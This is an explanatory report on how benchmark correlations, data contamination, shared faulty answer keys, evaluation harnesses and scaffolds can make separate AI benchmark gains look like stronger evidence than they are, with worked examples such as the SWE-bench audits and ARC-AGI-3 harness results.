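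Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Cartography* that, after accounting for general ability and size, models with only pre-training tended to do better on MuSR and worse on MATH. A sample that mixes these models with fine-tuned ones could therefore have a negative correlation between the two benchmarks, especially if its models are otherwise similar in ability.

The reversal matters for combining evidence because what two results show together depends on how often they occur together, as in Stegenga and Menon's murder case. Gains on both MATH and MuSR might be unsurprising in one population of models and unusual in another, so we can't use a single correlation to determine how much evidence the second gain adds.

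### Is there one general ability?

Since 1904, psychologists have known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis explains these correlations by modeling test scores as combinations of unobserved variables, called factors, plus error, with fewer factors than tests. A factor that affects every test is called a general factor, but finding one doesn't show that it corresponds to a single thing inside the person or model.

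Benchmark scores can show a strong general factor because the models tested span a wide range of release dates. Early models are worse at almost everything, so including them with later models produces high correlations whatever the benchmarks measure. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component accounts for 90 percent of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical human tests, but those models range from Llama 2 to much later reasoning models. Krakauer also found that the share fell from 92 to 64 percent between two periods, though this may be chance, since one period had only eight models and the other four.

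The number of factors also depends on how the researcher models the scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 19 BBH subtasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance, and scores on that factor rose with model size. Kearns concludes that such factors are partly proxies for size, and proposes a statistical model that includes size and lets scores flatten out near zero and 100 percent. The three largest factors in that model accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent.

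A version that allowed only for the flattening gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 percent), so little of this change seems to come from including size. The single dominant factor seems to have come largely from treating a five-point gain as equally meaningful at every level of performance.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, builds a common factor into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, fits a curve of roughly this form:

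expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula lets us compare models tested on different benchmarks. But because each model has only one C, the formula can't represent a model that is better than another at mathematics and worse at programming, and it treats that difference as error.

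Epoch AI justifies the assumption by pointing to the high agreement between benchmarks, whose median rank correlation is 0.73. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. The ECI correlates well with its component benchmarks, but this is weak support because the ECI is calculated from them.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds more than one factor in a looser analysis of the same data. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. A second, of borderline statistical significance, separates models that are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from other models. Several of Anthropic's Claude models are at one end of this second component, and several of OpenAI's models are at the other.

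### Shared ability or shared fault

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate because the benchmarks measure the same ability or because they share a flaw. For example, scores on two mathematics benchmarks will correlate if both require algebra, but also if the answers to both have leaked into some models' training text. Neither the correlation nor the effective dimensionality of the scores can distinguish these cases.

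Two imaginary suites each contain six benchmarks. In both, 30 percent of the variance in each score is noise that affects only that benchmark. The other 70 percent comes from ability in Suite A, but in Suite B most of it comes from a fault shared by all six benchmarks and unrelated to ability.

| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in each score from ability | 70% | 20% |
| Variance in each score from the shared fault | 0% | 50% |
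| Correlation between any two benchmarks | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Effective dimensionality | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Correlation among equally able models | 0 | 0.63 |
| Variance in the average of all six scores from ability | 93% | 27% |

In Suite A, the benchmarks are independent given a model's ability, because only their separate noise remains. Averaging them removes much of that noise, so the extra scores are useful even though the effective dimensionality is only 1.7. In Suite B, equally able models still have correlated scores because some benefit from the fault and others don't. Ability would account for less than 29 percent of the variance in the average no matter how many such benchmarks we added.

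Low effective dimensionality is therefore not in itself a reason to discount agreement between benchmarks. Sha and Zhao go too far when they conclude that only 28 percent of the leaderboard's scores carry independent information, since a second noisy measurement of the same ability can still make an estimate more accurate. Their advice to drop either BBH or MMLU-Pro is more reasonable, because the two benchmarks correlate at 0.96, which leaves little separate noise to average out.

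Whether a shared ability is harmless also depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model has a given level of mathematical ability, only the shared fault breaks conditional independence. But the developer claims that worked solutions produced the ability. If the extra training produced it instead, all four benchmarks would measure a real improvement, and the explanation would still be false. For a claim about what produced an ability, another cause of that ability breaks conditional independence just as a shared fault does, even if the benchmarks are perfect.

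Benchmark scores may also rise together because developers work on several separate abilities that customers want, rather than because of one shared ability or a shared fault. Epoch AI calls this a "contingent" world and contrasts it with a "deep" one, where a single ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. One explanation might account for gains in both mathematics and programming in the deep world, but in the contingent world each gain, though real, would need its own explanation.

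### What the leftover correlations can reveal

If we could compare models of exactly equal ability, any remaining correlation between benchmarks would be a warning. Researchers approximate this by estimating a general factor and examining the residuals, the parts of the scores that the factor doesn't predict. Suppose two of six benchmarks have leaked. Models that saw the leaked answers will do better than expected on both, so the residuals for those two benchmarks will be correlated.

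Hardy and colleagues did this with answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six structures and preferred one in which each question depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to its benchmark. Under all six, some pairs of questions remained more closely related than the structure allowed, so the questions weren't conditionally independent.

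They also assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the models. The more flexible structures still fit well, which suggests that much of the remaining correlation is shared across benchmarks. It would therefore be a mistake to treat each benchmark as separate evidence, even after accounting for general ability.

But these residuals may have causes other than faults. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a general factor on the Hugging Face leaderboard, with a leftover correlation between GPQA and MMLU-Pro that it attributes to a shared reliance on knowledge. That is plausible, since both benchmarks ask academic questions. But both also use multiple choice, so the correlation could arise because some models are better at choosing between options. Asking the same questions without options would help separate these explanations, because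 most of the correlation should remain if it comes from knowledge.

Individual errors can provide more detail than total scores. If models have similar overall ability, but those that get one question on a topic right also tend to get the others right, the models probably differ in a narrower ability. If the questions linked in this way share a publication date or a position for the correct option, rather than a topic, a fault in the test is more likely. Questions whose official answer is wrong are especially useful, because a model that works out the correct answer will lose the mark, while one that has memorised the key will gain it.

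Another check is to look for the general factor separately within each scoring method. *AGC-Bench* (2026) did this for creativity tests, where one factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance across 83 models and six domains. The factor persisted after the analysis removed differences in reasoning ability. It also persisted within the scoring methods tested, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. However, each method could have its own fault that produces a common factor among the benchmarks using it. There would be better evidence of a shared ability if the same models led under different methods.

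None of these analyses can detect a fault that affects every benchmark equally. Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they estimate it from the same scores that contain the fault. A factor analysis of Suite B would produce one factor that accounts for 70 percent of the variance and leaves no correlated residuals, exactly as in Suite A. Researchers would then label this mixture of ability and fault "general ability".

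Controlling for something outside the scores, such as model size, does little to separate ability from error. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between BBH subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. But larger models are more able in many respects, so this adjustment removed some real ability too, and the remaining 0.48 could come from better training data or from leaked questions. If the developers with the most resources also collect the most web text, their models may be both more able and more contaminated, and no statistical adjustment of the scores alone can separate the two effects.

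To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to change the suspected fault while leaving the ability alone, for example by writing new questions. As a broader test, Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. But outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

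### Weighting benchmarks for redundancy

A simple average gives more influence to whatever a suite tests most often. If five of ten columns are copies of one benchmark, that benchmark determines half of the average. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, reduce the weight of benchmarks whose written descriptions resemble many others:

weight of a benchmark ∝ 1 ÷ (sum of its similarities to every benchmark in the suite, including itself)

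Similarity is 1 for identical descriptions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a suite of ten benchmarks contains five copies of one benchmark and five unrelated ones. Each copy then gets a fifth of the normal weight, so the copies together determine a sixth of the average instead of half.

Lin and Lin tested this on 148 benchmarks, using scores that developers had reported for 354 model versions. When they added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking with Lin and Lin's weights and 1.95 with equal weights. This advantage could disappear when different models had scores on different benchmarks, because a group of similar benchmarks counted too little for a model with results from only one of them. Calculating the weights separately for each model fixed this.

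The weights made rankings more stable but had no detectable effect on how well the rankings predicted results on held-out benchmarks. Including more benchmarks did improve prediction, with the full collection raising the rank correlation with those results by about 0.035 over a selected ten. This is a good reason to keep related benchmarks and limit their combined influence, since even a similar test can provide a new measurement.

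Similar descriptions are a poor guide to shared faults, however, and Lin and Lin treat the two as separate questions. Weights based on descriptions would count two new mathematics exams for less because they cover the same subject, even if they had no questions in common. They could also leave a mathematics test and a history test with nearly full weight when the same software misread the answers to both. Weights based on correlations between scores would instead penalise the benchmarks in Suite A for correlations that reflect a real ability.

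To test a causal explanation, the developer needs to know how often the four benchmarks would rise together if worked solutions had no effect. Correlations between benchmark scores across existing models don't quite measure this. BBH and MMLU-Pro might correlate at 0.96 because recent training methods happen to improve both, and a new kind of training text could still improve only one. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that high correlations may reflect distinct abilities that currently vary together. The developer could estimate how often the benchmarks rise together by repeating the control run with irrelevant text several times and recording which benchmarks improve in each run.

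## How does overlapping data link tests that look separate?

The developer could learn from repeated control runs how often its four benchmarks rise together, but not why. One possible reason is shared data. The benchmarks' answers may have leaked into the same training text, their questions may come from the same source, or their answer keys may contain the same mistakes.

### Test questions in the training data

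The clearest evidence of contamination is a model that writes out test questions that were not in its prompt. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for this in four base models. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, as evaluators usually do, but let it continue after it had answered, which makes a base model produce more questions in the same format. They counted a test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, its options and the reference answer.

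Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes went through a test set in order. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one programming problem. The table compares it with a DeepSeek base model.

| Benchmark | Subject | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, % leaked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, % leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | 96.3 | 9.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 85.4 | 0 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 80.1 | 0.8 |
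| GPQA | Advanced science | 34.6 | 0 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 0 | 0 |

A single decision about what to put in the training text could have raised a model's scores in programming, science and arithmetic, so someone who saw only the high scores might mistake them for several separate signs of a good model.

Hidden tests can leak too. Terminal-Bench gives models tasks to carry out on a computer and grades them with tests they can't see. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, stated rules that appear only in those tests. Qin and colleagues repeated the check by prompting the model to list its instructions. It included such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 6. On a task that asked for four-part harmony, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test enforces.

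A model could guess some of these rules, since vocal ranges are standard knowledge among choral composers. Guessing is less able to explain the difference between the two models, though the newer one may also be better at guessing.

### Benchmarks with the same parent

MATH500 contains 500 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, an older collection of competition problems. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI created the split for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) because they wanted to train on the other 4,500. A developer who does the same can report a MATH500 score for a model that wasn't trained on any MATH500 questions. But the model's score on the full MATH test would be badly contaminated, and the model would have been trained on problems very similar to those in MATH500.

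*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts even this practice as contamination. It distinguishes exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and items from the same distribution, such as the other half of a randomly divided benchmark. The last category is too broad for most purposes, because it includes a benchmark's own official training set. Practice on similar problems weakens the score as evidence of general mathematical ability, but it doesn't undermine a claim that the model can solve problems of that kind.

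MMLU-Pro took many of its questions from MMLU and gave them up to ten options instead of four. The extra options make guessing harder but don't help much against a model that has memorized the text of the right answer. Gains on both benchmarks could therefore come from the same leaked questions and answers.

HumanEval+ uses the programming problems from HumanEval with more thorough tests. For ERNIE, Qin and colleagues' rule counts 96.3 percent of HumanEval as leaked but only 6.1 percent of HumanEval+. The likely reason is that the rule requires an exact match with each benchmark's own reference solution, and the two benchmarks' solutions differ. Because the problems are the same, the low figure doesn't make HumanEval+ an independent check.

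Tests in the SWE-bench family are connected in both ways, by shared items and by a shared method of construction. Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug report or feature request that programmers have already resolved in a public software project. The model receives the report and the old code, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks in 2024 and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Every Verified task is therefore also in SWE-bench. SWE-bench Pro has different tasks, but its makers also built them from the histories of software projects.

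### Imitations and practice

Training data can overlap with a benchmark without copying it. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues found that training data generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained close matches to test problems. The people who used this data may not have known about the overlap, because a language model asked for programming exercises can produce versions of ones it has seen. Yang and colleagues also trained a model with 13 billion weights on reworded test questions, and it matched GPT-4 on the benchmarks those questions came from.

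A model can also improve by practising the type of task, even if it never sees leaked or imitated items. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) treats this as a separate cause of inflated scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tested the effect of such practice by fine-tuning older and newer models on the same practice data for MMLU and GSM8K. The newer models had outscored older ones pre-trained with similar amounts of computation, but most of that advantage disappeared after the fine-tuning.

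Practice at laying out answers is a serious rival to the developer's explanation. Worked solutions teach a model to set out its steps and finish with a clearly marked answer, which could raise its scores on four mathematics benchmarks even if it learned no mathematics. To test this, the developer could give the control model the same number of worked solutions from another subject, laid out in the same way.

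### What each method of detection misses

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Why it may give a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Copies of test items in the training data or the model's output | Rewordings, translations and practice on the format | Some test items can be worked out from others |
| Date cut-off | Better results on questions from before the end of training | New questions that closely resemble old ones | The newer questions may be harder |
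| Newly written twin test | Reliance on the original items | Practice on a style that both tests share | The twin may be harder |
| Perturbed items | Recall of exact answers | Memorised methods that still work after the change | The change may make the item harder |

Text matching is most useful to developers, because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. They can search the model's output instead, as Qin and colleagues did, but the results can mislead. For example, the WinoGrande benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can often produce the other. All four models appeared to leak between 12.6 and 14.4 percent of the benchmark, but Qin and colleagues don't count this as evidence of contamination.

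They also warn that finding no leaked items doesn't prove that the training data was clean. A model that learned MATH500 problems from scattered web pages might never reproduce them in the order of the test file, but could still complete a problem when given its beginning. Partial-prompt completion, the test that revealed Qwen2.5's familiarity with MATH500, is better at detecting this kind of leak.

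A date cut-off rules out copying only if the evaluator knows when all training ended, including any later fine-tuning. Even then, a question published last week may be an old one with new numbers.

A twin test can check for memorisation without anyone knowing what was in the training data. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, new problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both. This was good evidence that those models were not relying on memorised GSM8K answers, though practice on short word problems would raise scores on both tests.

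MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, 2026) applies a similar idea to programming. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updates the tests to match. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions of the tasks.

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, % solved | 75.8 | 83.8 |
| Modified tasks, % solved | 62.5 | 68.0 |
| Drop (points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

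Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may be overfitted to the original tasks. That is plausible, but scores would also drop if the modified tasks were harder. The drop could also understate the overfitting, because a memorised solution may still be partly useful after a small change. A model that had certainly never seen DeepSWE would be a good comparison, since any drop in its score would have to come from the difficulty of the modified tasks. Kimi stayed ahead on the modified tasks, though its lead fell from 8.0 to 5.5 points.

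### When a leak inflates scores only a little

A leaked question can raise a score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. The most that leaks can add is therefore

maximum inflation = share of questions leaked × (1 − accuracy on those questions without the leak)

If 10 percent of the questions leak and the model would have answered 90 percent of those correctly anyway, the leak adds at most one percentage point to the score. If the model would have answered only 20 percent of them correctly, the leak could add up to eight points.

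We rarely know how a model would have done without the leak. Qin and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every leaked question as wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, this reduced the average score from 77.95 to 76.48 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and from 79.86 to 78.55 for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base, so the leaks they detected explain at most 1.5 points of either average. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models.

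But ERNIE's drop is an upper limit on the effect of the detected leaks, and the real effect could be much smaller. On GSM8K, its score fell from 91.21 to 17.21. These scores and the share of leaked questions imply that ERNIE answered about 92 percent of the leaked problems correctly and about 86 percent of the others. If the others are a fair comparison, the leak added about 5 points to the score, not 74. On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives about 99 percent for leaked questions and 97 percent for the rest.

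The comparison may not be fair, because ERNIE could have trained on the other questions too without reciting them exactly. In that case, the leak added more than the comparison suggests. A twin test for GSM8K would help settle this.

### The SWE-bench audits

By early 2026, the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

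They found serious problems in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test, for example, failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the task. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't part of the task, and the remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

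These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3, and faulty tests make tasks difficult. But they correspond to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84 percent, so the apparent slowdown near 80 percent may have come from the benchmark.

Some models had also seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each task, for up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5 knew the answers and might have given hints, so a second model checked the most serious cases for hints. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so the audit shows that there was contamination but not how much it raised scores.

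OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the six-month rise in the best score. A gain of this size on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that a model has become better at programming, though these tasks aren't necessarily the ones behind that rise.

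OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found much less contamination. In July it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken.

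The two reviews agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Both covered only tasks that the first filter had flagged, so neither could find a fault that the filter had missed. The engineers also had access to the automated analysis, although they had to form their own judgement first.

The faults in Pro can lower or raise scores. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the main problem engineers chose most often was overly lenient tests, which can pass incomplete work. The other broken tasks they identified make up about 25 percent of the benchmark. If a sound solution failed all of those, no model could legitimately score much above 75 percent, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3 percent. Models may have guessed or remembered some unstated requirements, or some of the tasks may be less broken than the engineers thought.

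Broken tasks can't explain all of the progress on Pro. The best pass rate rose by 57 points in eight months, from 23.3 percent, and broken tasks could account for only about 30 of those points, even if models had gone from failing all of those tasks to passing all of them. But gains on Verified and Pro are weaker evidence together than they seem. Moving from Verified to Pro reduced the risk of contamination without removing the other fault, because both benchmarks use tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change.

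### When errors in the answer key cancel out

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original and very difficult mathematics problems. Most of them are private, which limits leaks, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it released a new version in June. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent of the original 350.

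If each of those errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58 percent on the old version. Earlier claims about the share of FrontierMath problems that models could not solve are therefore unreliable. Claims that one model outperformed another have held up better. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the new version but rankings stayed similar.

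For example, suppose 16 percent of the answers in an answer key are wrong, and models never give those wrong answers by chance.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B, if it has learned the key's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Marks from questions with a correct key | 75.6 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Marks from questions with a wrong key | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Reported score | 75.6% | 67.2% | 83.2% |

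The errors lower Model A's score by 14.4 points but shrink its lead over Model B by only 1.6 points, from 10 to 8.4. The comparison is invalid if one model has learned the errors.

The 16 percent figure comes from *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark about how quickly a program's running time and memory use grow with the size of its input. Software produces the official answers by running each program on larger and larger inputs. In samples of 125 programs each, these answers agreed with human reviewers for 84 percent of programs on running time and 82 percent on memory.

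Chambon and colleagues argue that errors of this size need not distort comparisons between models. If the software consistently misjudges a certain kind of program, it does so for every model. Random errors could favour one model over another, but these seem much rarer. When the researchers used the software to regrade 12,800 attempts by models, about 97 percent got the same result. This rate measures only consistency, since the software can make the same mistake twice.

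The argument also assumes that no model has learned the software's mistakes. Chambon and colleagues cite a 2021 image-recognition study by Northcutt and colleagues in which learned mistakes did affect rankings. Larger models had picked up systematic labelling errors from their training data. When the test included more of the images that had been mislabelled, and answers were scored against corrected labels, a smaller model overtook a larger one.

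Errors in a test can also favor some models over others without any leak. If a test requires an unstated function name, a model that follows common naming habits has an advantage over an equally good one that doesn't.

A benchmark that reuses another benchmark's problems can also inherit its faulty tests. BigO(Bench) takes its problems from Code Contests, as several other programming benchmarks do. Chambon and colleagues cite a check of 10,166 Code Contests problems, which found that the tests for more than 4,000 of them rejected almost every correct solution. They avoided most of the faulty tests by keeping only problems that at least 50 human solutions had passed. Benchmarks that didn't filter the problems could all underestimate models for the same reason.

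The developer in our example is comparing a retrained model with a control, so errors in the benchmarks' answer keys should largely cancel out. But if the developer's worked solutions came from the same websites as the test questions, they may contain the same wrong answers as the keys. The developer can check this by comparing how often each model gives official answers that are known to be wrong.

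## How does common tooling make separate tests fail together?

Benchmarks that share no questions can still depend on the same software. If the developer runs its four benchmarks through one harness, a fault in that harness can change all four scores. Comparing the retrained model with a control cancels the fault's effect only if the fault affects both models equally. Training on worked solutions changes how a model writes as well as what it knows, so the most suspect tools are those whose results depend on how an answer is written.

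### From question to score

Most harnesses cut off an answer after a set number of tokens. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and varied only this limit.

| Limit (tokens) | % correct | % of answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

A tight limit on output length lowers scores, especially for models that write long answers. The same model scored only 8.4 percent with a limit of 256 when Verma let it reason before answering. If worked solutions taught the developer's model to write longer answers, a tight limit could hide a real gain on all four benchmarks.

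The answer parser is the part of the harness that finds the final answer in the model's output. Verma saved one set of outputs and scored it with three parsers. Taking the last number in each output gave 90.37 percent, and taking the number after a "####" marker gave 87.87 percent. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign gave 54.59 percent because it often picked up an intermediate step. When parsers like these make mistakes, they mostly miss correct answers. This gives an advantage to models that write in the expected form, as the developer's retrained model may have learned to do.

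A prompt template can affect one family of models much more than another. Some harnesses score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, rather than by reading a written answer. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-14B scored between 75.2 and 77.2 percent in three compatible set-ups. It scored 21.1 percent, worse than guessing, when the harness used a chat template and read the probabilities at a position where the model didn't reliably put the letter. The gap between set-ups was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model. A researcher who used this chat-template set-up on several benchmarks would keep finding that Qwen was worse than Mistral.

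The order of worked examples in a prompt can change a model's score. Verma put the same five examples in five different orders, and Qwen3-8B's MMLU score ranged from 35.8 to 69.8 percent. Yet large evaluation suites often use one fixed prompt. Shah and Chaudhari (2025) point out in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* that HELM, a widely used suite from Stanford, does this. They tried five prompting methods on six models and found that the choice of method could materially change the leaderboard.

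The inference engine, the program that runs the model's weights, is easier to overlook. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, in which one reasoning model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five engines with the same weights and prompts. Some of the variation came from default settings and some from tiny numerical differences, so we can't predict its direction. Among papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36 percent named the engine, so readers often can't tell whether two studies used the same one.

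*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, has a good design for locating such faults. It compares four scores:

1. The original outputs, scored by the benchmark's own rule.
2. The same outputs, scored by a simple pattern-matching rule.
3. New outputs from a standard prompt and settings, scored by that same pattern-matching rule.
4. Those new outputs, scored by another language model.

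Each step changes either how the model produces its answers or how the harness scores them. For example, a large change between steps 1 and 2 must come from scoring.

### Agent software and ARC-AGI-3

When a model acts over many steps, for example to edit files or play a game, it needs agent software, also called a scaffold. The scaffold controls which information from earlier steps the model can use, which tools it has and when it must stop.

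ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's latest model in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

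| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | Provider Adapter, % |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, came out on the same day but were obtained at different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores differ by 35.9 points.

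The harness also affects whether extra reasoning appears to explain Astra's success. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter, where scores have little room to rise. A researcher who saw only the Standard scores would conclude that extra reasoning explains the success, but would conclude the opposite from the Provider Adapter scores alone.

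OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the benchmark's official harness held its models back. It reported that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. With retained reasoning and condensed history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and these figures don't separate the effects of the two settings. But ARC Prize's own results for Astra also suggest that the harness held models back. A harness that discards memory will lower scores on any long task, especially for models trained to rely on that memory.

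Comparisons between models can go wrong for the same reason. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, of 99.9 percent for Astra with 7.8 percent for Sol. The two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. When both models use that harness, the difference falls from 92.1 points to 54.9.

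### Does the capability belong to the model?

Harding and Sharadin argue that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some favourable set of background conditions. A harness that only lets Astra keep its own reasoning seems to be such a condition, so the capability is Astra's. A harness that included a program for solving the games would be different, because the program would supply the skill.

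The harder cases lie in between. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people it tested had no such tools. That is right for comparing Astra with people. But the solvers are also evidence of what Astra itself can do with an ordinary code interpreter, since it wrote them.

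Researchers can change the model and the harness separately to find out what the software contributes. Sol scored only 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and condensed history, although on a different set of games, and Astra scored 62.7 without the Provider Adapter. Neither the features nor the model alone can explain a score near 100. We can't divide the credit into percentages, just as we can't with jointly required attention heads. An explanation of the 99.9 score has to include both, but an explanation of why Astra beats Sol in the same harness can focus on the models.

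Agent software affects scores on other benchmarks too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. Smaller tests can exaggerate such effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching the scaffold changed GPT-4o's result by 4 tasks out of 15, but repeating one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its result by 2.

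Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well rankings would hold up under new conditions. Suppose *V* is the variance in scores due to lasting differences between models, *W* is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and *a* is the number of scaffolds in the test. However many tasks the test contains, the reliability of its model ranking can't exceed

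*V* ÷ (*V* + *W*/*a*)

If *V* and *W* are equal, this ceiling is 0.50 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.80 with four. Adding tasks can't raise it, because the same mismatch between a model and its scaffold affects every task.

Across the benchmarks they analysed, Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems (a model with its scaffold), but only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by about 0.10 at most. The estimates of *W* are rough, since the nine benchmarks in their main dataset had only two or three scaffolds each, but the difference is large enough to matter for explanations. Several agent benchmarks run with one scaffold can give stable evidence about the system and much weaker evidence about the model.

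### When one model marks another

Many harnesses use a language model as a judge, particularly when answers are too varied for a parser. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the models it grades, it will accept some of their wrong answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected multiple-choice answers from 71 models on HELM and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard, with more than 12,000 questions in each. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

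| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 74 percent agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

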